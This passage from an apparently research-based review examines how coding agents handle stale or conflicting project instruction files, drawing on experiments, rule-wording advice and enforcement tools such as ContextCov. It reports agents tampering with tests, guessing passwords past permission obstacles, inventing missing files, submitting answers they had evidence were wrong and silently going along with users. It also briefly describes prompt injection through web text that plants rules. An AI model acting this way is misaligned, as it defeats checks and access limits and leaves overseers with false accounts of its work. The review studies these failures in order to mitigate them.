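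In code-repair tasks, information about missing rules and limits, the kind closest to a project rule, kept more of its value when it arrived late. The success rate was 81% when the information arrived after 10% of the steps and 68% when it arrived after 90%, against 56% without it. These figures come from only 18 versions of coding tasks, some of them very short. They suggest that a late answer about a rule is still useful, perhaps because an agent can revise a patch more easily than start again with a different goal.

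Left to themselves, the agents in the study asked late or not at all. Each model completed 100 sessions across seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The best time to ask about a rule that contradicts the code is usually after checking the history but before writing anything that depends on the choice. In the npm case, that means before installing the library.

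### When a required fact is missing

Tasks that agents can't complete correctly also show how readily they speak up. In one experiment in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, the code depended on eight values, each recorded in its own file. The researchers withheld all eight and counted how often the agent reported that it was blocked.

| Model and harness | Reported being blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 runs |
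| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 0 of 6 |

The model clearly matters, because the number of runs in which the agent reported the problem ranged from 1 to 8 in Claude Code alone. The harness may matter too, but Codex CLI and opencode ran different models, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. All the runs with those two harnesses ended in confident but wrong changes. Haiku invented the missing file in three of its eight runs. It reported the problem at a similar rate, 13.5%, in a larger set of 96 runs, so its low figure isn't just due to chance in a small sample.

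These rates are only indirect evidence about conflicts. An agent missing a required value has nothing correct to write, whereas an agent with a stale rule can follow either the rule or the repository's practice and may not notice there is anything to ask. Reporting rates can also differ between the two situations. Claude Sonnet reported being blocked in a quarter of these runs, but Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 named the conflict in nearly every run of Xu and Wu's experiment. The studies may have used different versions of Sonnet, which could explain part of the gap.

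In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when they should. The researchers put obstacles into bug-fixing tasks, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. Agents usually had enough evidence of the obstacle after seven or eight steps, but then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. Some agents guessed passwords or tampered with tests.

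A tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7%. It also led to some needless handoffs. In ten runs, an agent gave up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. The drop suggests that agents ask or stop too rarely partly because their set-up gives them no approved way to do so. When rules and code conflict, that way should be a question or a report, because following either the rules or the code usually works, and stopping leaves the rest of the task undone.

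### Reporting a conflict without resolving it

An agent can describe a conflict accurately and still make the wrong choice, as Claude Code did in most of Xu and Wu's runs. Its reports could also mislead, because a reader told that four modules "go against CLAUDE.md" might conclude that the modules need fixing when the line in CLAUDE.md was wrong.

The same gap appears when agents could have asked for help. Trinh and colleagues classed 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on the HiL-Bench database tasks as pursuing the wrong goal or making up information. In 8 of the 20, the agent submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that it was wrong.

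Some agents don't mention the conflict at all. In a test from *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026), a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex CLI silently went along with the user in all six replies, and Claude Code in none. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and all six in opencode, which suggests that the harness matters, although six replies are very few. The conflict was between the user and the documentation, so the results show whether agents disclose a contradiction, not whether they would follow a documented rule over the existing code.

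A report in the final reply also comes after the agent has written the code. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a way to get one earlier. Just before the agent starts writing, it is prompted to say where it has concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from the task description. It then checks each of these choices against the description and completes the task. The method deals with departures from a task description, but a harness could use the same step for conflicts between rules and code. The agent would list the conflicts while changing course is still easy, and a user who was present could object before the agent wrote any code.

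### A report on the npm conflict

A useful report lets a maintainer check the agent's decision without repeating the investigation. This example uses the history from the illustrative calculation, with invented dates and commit identifiers:

```
Added date-fns with pnpm, although AGENTS.md contains "use npm".

Rule:      "use npm", AGENTS.md line 12, added 14 November 2025
           (3f9c2ab), when only package-lock.json existed
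Practice:  pnpm-lock.yaml and the pnpm build, both added 6 May 2026
           (b71e04d) in a reviewed pull request
Choice:    pnpm, because the build installs from pnpm-lock.yaml
Checked:   frozen pnpm install and all tests pass
Not done:  AGENTS.md is unchanged

Proposed correction to AGENTS.md, line 12:
- use npm
+ use pnpm

If the team plans to return to npm, keep the line and redo this install.
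```

The first sentence gives the choice, in case the user reads nothing else. The dates are the main evidence that the rule is stale, and the commit identifiers let the maintainer verify them in a minute. The last sentence gives the most likely reason the diagnosis could be wrong.

Agents can easily forget the lines on what they checked and left undone. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 3,149 help requests written by agents. The model judged that nearly all fully described the obstacle and the help needed, but that 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as which changes it had saved and whether it had tested them.

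A small conflict, such as one over a style preference, needs only one sentence: "I used logging, as the existing modules do, although CLAUDE.md prescribes print()." If every reply ended with a page of these, users would probably stop reading them and miss the one about money. When an agent works unattended, it should report conflicts in the pull request description, where the reviewer will see them before merging.

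### Whether the agent should edit the instruction file

In the example, the agent proposes a correction but doesn't make it. That may seem overcautious, since a one-line edit would prevent the same conflict in every later session. Agents rarely make such edits unprompted, and none did in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment with broken references.

However, an edit to the instruction file has a much wider effect than an edit to the code. If the agent wrongly uses pnpm for one library, someone has to redo one install. If it also changes the rule, every later agent will read "use pnpm" and probably comply. Suppose again that the diagnosis has a 6% chance of being wrong, and that a wrong rule wastes ten minutes of each later session. The expected loss is 0.6 minutes per session, so after two sessions the total exceeds the minute a maintainer would need to check the proposed line.

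A wrong edit is also hard to detect later, because agents that follow the new line will make pnpm look like the team's settled practice. If the old line described a practice the team planned to adopt, the edit may delete the only written record of that plan.

Letting an agent change the instruction file freely is also a security risk. An attacker could use text on a web page to trick the agent into adding an instruction to the file, and every later session would then load that instruction as a project rule.

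The case for letting the agent correct the documentation is strongest for broken references, where the repository shows the right replacement. In pyflow, an agent that has just run the tests in `tests/analysis/ifds` knows that the documented path is wrong and which path works. If the user allows changes outside the task, the agent can correct that line in a separate commit, so a reviewer can accept or reject it independently of the bug fix.

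For conventions, prohibitions and tool choices, the agent should propose the wording and leave the decision to a maintainer, because the right wording depends on what the team wants. An agent whose changes reach the main branch without human review shouldn't edit the instruction file unless someone has asked it to.

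## How can a team keep its rules and its code in agreement?

Conflicts between rules and code are hard to resolve when the instruction file doesn't show what the team meant. The person who writes a line in that file usually knows whether it describes the code, restricts it or sets a goal, and can record this in a few extra words. Automated checks can then find many of the lines that no longer match the code, but a person still has to decide which of the two should change.

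### Wording a rule for later readers

Suppose the instruction file of an online shop contains the line "Money is in whole cents", and an agent finds floating-point amounts in one folder. The line could be an outdated description, a rule that somebody broke, or a goal the team hasn't reached. Each of these versions removes the ambiguity:

```
Description
The code in src/billing/ stores money as whole cents. If the code
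differs, follow the code and report this line.

Firm rule
Store money as whole cents everywhere in src/, because floating-point
amounts caused wrong invoice totals. There are no exceptions. Report
any floating-point amount as a bug.

Target rule
Store money as whole cents in new code in src/, because floating-point
amounts caused wrong invoice totals. src/reports/ and src/imports/
still use floating point. The payments team is converting them to
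cents, so don't convert them as part of another task.
```

The target rule's list of exceptions makes later violations easier to interpret. A floating-point amount in `src/reports/` is expected, but one in `src/billing/` is drift. The list will go out of date as the team converts each folder, but this does little harm because the rule also gives the direction of change. An agent that finds whole cents in `src/reports/` can infer that the conversion has reached that folder.

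A rule should give a reason that a later reader can check. Kearns's sample rule forbids running `npm install` inside individual packages because a single top-level pnpm-lock.yaml manages the dependencies. Kubo's AGENTS.md, a real example, requires `make build` instead of `go build` because the project's build file supplies settings that the plain command lacks.

Some rules can be written without stating facts that will change. *Editing Agent Instructions*, a contributor guide from the verl-omni software project, recommends telling agents what to search for instead of giving a fixed path, and giving the command that prints a setting instead of the setting's value. The agent then has to look up the fact in every session, so this suits facts that few tasks need. If most tasks use a test command, it is probably worth writing out the exact command and keeping it up to date.

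The experiments on rules and code have not compared these wordings. But Xu and Wu found that one sentence about which source to follow reversed what agents did, so a similar statement inside a rule would probably influence them too.

### Which lines are worth keeping

Every line in an instruction file can go out of date, so a team should know what it gains from each one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. They ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular projects that had no instruction file, and on 138 tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written one. The agents worked with no file, a generated file or, in the 12 projects, the developers' own file.

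Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4% on average, while generated files lowered it by 0.5% in the popular projects and 2% in the others. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Both kinds made the agents do more work. Generated files increased costs by 20 to 23% on average, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

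The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. This suggests that a stale line about a package manager would also influence them, although the study did not test stale lines.

Overviews of the repository did not help agents find the relevant code faster, so descriptions of the folder layout are good candidates for removal, at least in projects with other documentation. Kearns notes that generated files did improve results, by 2.7% on average, when the researchers removed all other documentation.

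File length by itself had no significant effect on the results, but a shorter file takes less upkeep and has fewer lines that can become wrong. verl-omni limits its AGENTS.md to 200 lines and asks contributors to remove or merge something whenever they add a rule.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs on 17 tasks, though the study was small enough that it could easily have missed a large effect. One line did seem to help. The context file for opshin, a compiler, contains a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result is exploratory and comes from only a few tasks, but the warning is a good example of a fact that an agent can't easily see in the code.

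Both studies measured success by whether tests passed. Tests rarely detect a broken style convention or a forbidden import, so these results don't show that rules about style or imports are useless.

When a line is already wrong, correcting it is the first choice and deleting it is the second. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that correcting a stale line works better than deleting it, and *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* recommends deleting an outdated standard rather than leaving it in place. This doesn't apply to a target rule, which isn't wrong just because the code breaks it.

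### Checking when a rule is written, when code changes and when the file loads

A team can compare its rules with its code at three moments, and each suits different conflicts.

| Moment | Conflicts it can reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes or edits a rule | Paths that were never right, rules the code already breaks, contradictions with other lines | Ghimire and Damian found such errors afterwards, but did not test a check before merging |
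| Someone changes the code | Names of deleted files or libraries, new violations of checkable rules | Treude and Baltes found stale names this way, but did not follow a team that used the check |
| The harness loads the file | Missing paths and wrong tools on the current branch, including errors in user-level files | A suggestion, not yet tested |

The best time to find out what the team intends by a rule is when it is written, because its author is there to ask. If a check finds 107 imports of a package that a new rule bans, the author can explain whether they are exceptions, old code awaiting conversion or imports the author didn't know about. Most of the broken import rules in Ghimire and Damian's study conflicted with code that was already there, so checking the rules when they were written could have revealed the conflicts immediately. Sharma proposes "instruction tests" that compare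 the code with a changed instruction file before the team merges the change.

When code changes, the simplest check looks for names that have disappeared. Treude and Baltes point out that their method needs only git's own search command and can run in an automated build. An even rougher version lists paths that don't exist:

```
# List paths in AGENTS.md that do not exist in the repository
grep -oE '[A-Za-z0-9_.-]+(/[A-Za-z0-9_.-]+)+' AGENTS.md |
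  sed 's/[.]$//' | sort -u |
while read -r path; do
  [ -e "$path" ] || echo "Not found: $path"
done
```

This would have found `tests/ifds` in pyflow's outdated test command. It would also wrongly report "and/or" and the library name `@prisma/client`, so it should print a warning rather than stop the build. Treude and Baltes also suggest alerting developers when they change code without updating the related lines in the instruction file. That could help when a team deliberately changes its style, since no name disappears.

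A project's build has no access to the user-level rule files on its developers' machines, but the harness loads them and could check them. It could check each path, compare the package manager named in the file with the lockfile, and add a warning to any line that fails, so that the agent would receive the warning with the rule. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that harnesses guard against stale paths and test commands that run no tests.

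These checks can find a missing folder or a mismatched package manager almost instantly, but they can't show what the team intends. To check a style convention, a program would also need a precise definition of it.

### How ContextCov turns rules into checks

Sharma's ContextCov goes further and checks an agent's work against the instruction file while the agent is still working. It does this in six steps:

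1. A program splits the file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the whole project.
2. A language model rewrites each instruction as a complete statement, such as "For backend testing, use the pytest framework".
3. The model sorts the statements into rules about commands, code patterns, project structure, and design principles that need judgement.
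4. For commands, code patterns and structure, Claude Code writes small Python checks, tries them out and revises them. For design principles, it writes criteria for a reviewing model.
5. During a task, a wrapper intercepts commands. If the agent enters `npm`, the wrapper runs the relevant checks and starts the real npm only if they pass. Other checks examine the files.
6. If a check fails, the agent receives the rule and the details of the violation, and can then correct its work. Design principles produce only warnings.

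Sharma tested the same agent on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects with the instruction file alone, with comments from a second language model that reviewed its patch, or with ContextCov. The reviewing model and ContextCov could each give up to five rounds of feedback.

| | File alone | Reviewing model | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final patches with no detected violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
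| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The compliance result is weaker than it looks because Sharma scored the patches with the same checks that had given the agent feedback. The reviewing model reported no problems in 30.1% of the final patches made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the file alone. The experiment therefore shows that agents can satisfy executable checks, but not that a human reviewer would find the code more compliant.

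There is moderate evidence that ContextCov's checks help the agent fix bugs. With the checks, the agent fixed 22 bugs that it had missed with the file alone, and missed 9 that it had fixed with the file alone. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance in a single comparison (p = 0.031), but Sharma made three comparisons and did not correct for that. The checks at least don't seem to have reduced the number of bugs the agent fixed.

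### When the enforced rule is stale

The ContextCov experiment provides little evidence about stale rules. The 12 projects had no instruction files from the time of the tasks, so Sharma generated them from existing documentation, lint settings and build configuration. The instructions for generating these files required every rule to have support in the repository, which should have kept most outdated rules out.

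Enforcing the documented rule could make things worse in a pnpm project with a leftover "use npm" line. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, and in Sharma's example, "Use pnpm" blocks npm and two other package managers everywhere. By the same logic, "use npm" would block pnpm. Even an agent that had worked out from the history that the project now uses pnpm would have to run npm, and the automated build would then fail. If the rule were only in prose, the agent could choose pnpm.

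Sharma argues that such a failure is useful because it forces someone to correct either the action or the rule. This is plausible if a developer is watching. In an unattended session, the agent may just do what the check requires. Sharma suggests that the agent could instead propose a correction to the instruction file, but the experiment didn't test this.

A team can reduce the risk by reading the generated checks, which ContextCov stores in a file where developers can edit or disable them. For target rules, the team can also limit some checks to new changes, so old code doesn't cause an error each time.

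### Moving a rule from prose into tools

Package managers, linters and automated builds can enforce many rules without a language model. A rule that becomes wrong also has different effects in these tools than it does in prose.

| Where the rule is | If an agent breaks it | If the rule goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Often nothing, unless a reviewer notices | Agents may follow it for months |
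| Package-manager setting | The install usually stops | The right tool may fail, so developers soon notice |
| Linter | It reports the file and line | It rejects code the team wants, so someone changes the setting |
| Automated build | The build fails before the change is merged | Correct changes fail, including those by people |

A team is likely to correct an outdated tool setting quickly because it interrupts everyone's work, whereas an outdated line in an instruction file mainly affects agents, which often work around it without telling anyone.

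Kearns advises moving rules into formatters and automated checks where these can enforce them reliably. Dos Santos and colleagues found 62 projects that repeated lint rules in prose. Those projects could delete the prose version so that it can't contradict the lint rules. In the npm example, the team could name pnpm in the devEngines field of package.json and delete "use npm". The agent would then learn to use pnpm from the same file that blocks npm.

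A linter can also enforce a target rule if the team lists the old files as exceptions. New files then have to comply, and developers remove each old file from the list when they convert it. The length of the list shows how much work is left, which a phrase such as "being phased out" doesn't.

Goals, reasons and rules that need judgement still have to be written in prose. A linter can't check whether a new function belongs in the central package or a separate one, for example. Enforcement also takes work to set up, which may not be worthwhile for a rule that agents already follow.

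### What happened to code after 160 rule updates

If a team updates its rules, its code may change to match. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 83 open-source projects built with AI code editors such as Cursor. They selected 160 new or modified rules that were checkable from the files and used a language model to judge whether up to five commits before and after each update complied with the rule.

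Average compliance rose from 49% before the update to 72% after it. It was highest, at 76%, in the commit that contained the update itself, and fell to about 65% by the fourth and fifth commits afterwards. The change depended heavily on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency management | 33% | 98% |
| Code style | 70% | 77% |
| Project documentation | 34% | 40% |

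These figures don't show that the updates caused the improvement, and Cai and colleagues don't claim that they did. A developer who adds a rule often changes the code to match in the same commit, which would explain the peak there. Many of the updates also introduced new rules, so the 49% means that about half of the earlier work happened to comply already, not that anyone had disobeyed the rules.

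Cai and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the later fall, outdated rules and the growing amount of text that the model has to process, but they tested neither. Half of the projects had a single contributor and 60% had fewer than 50 commits, so the results may not apply to a large team.

Because the result for documentation was weak, the researchers recommended rules with a clear trigger. Their example requires an update to `docs/api.md` whenever files under `src/api` change, rather than making a general request to follow the specifications. A build can check that both changed together, but not whether the new text is correct.

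Cai and colleagues also examined why developers changed their rules. Of 504 changes with a clear reason, 93 updated a rule to match changed code, and only 9 removed obsolete or redundant rules. Most of the rest added background information or extended the rules to new parts of the project. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found that 67.3% of the files in Cursor's older instruction format never changed after their creation. A team that wants to remove outdated rules probably needs to schedule the work.

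### Upkeep by people and agents

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes one procedure for engineers. An engineer who receives a review comment adds a rule only if the same mistake could plausibly recur elsewhere. If an existing rule is too broad or too narrow, the engineer rewrites it and keeps its identifier. The team checks for overlapping rules from time to time and settles conflicts in ordinary pull requests. Keeping the identifier should help with later diagnosis, because engineers can search the history for the rule even after its wording has changed.

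Agents can do part of this work. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that updates a library of rules when a user corrects an agent. The system must decide, for example, whether the correction is a new requirement or replaces an old one. In a test on 16 real corrections from three users, it chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, and in 13 it also identified the right existing rule. It did about as well when the library contained 497 rules. But each update starts with a user's correction, so the test doesn't show whether the system could find a stale rule that nobody had complained about.

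A team could find those by having an agent compare the instruction file with the code every week. For repairs, Treude and Baltes propose using a conventional program to find names that no longer exist, then a language model to search the history for their replacements. They did not build or test the repair step, but they suggest measuring it by whether the proposed name matches the actual rename. The pyflow test folder would be an easy case, since the history records where the tests were moved.

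As with conflicts found during other tasks, the agent should propose its corrections in a pull request and leave questions about conventions to a maintainer. The team has to assign this work, because agents rarely correct the file unprompted.

Some agents also store notes from earlier sessions, which can become outdated in the same way. If each note included the file and commit it came from, the agent could check whether the file had since changed before relying on the note. This check would flag "the tests are in tests/ifds" as soon as the folder moved, but a note such as "the team prefers print()" would be harder to check because the team can change its mind without changing any file.
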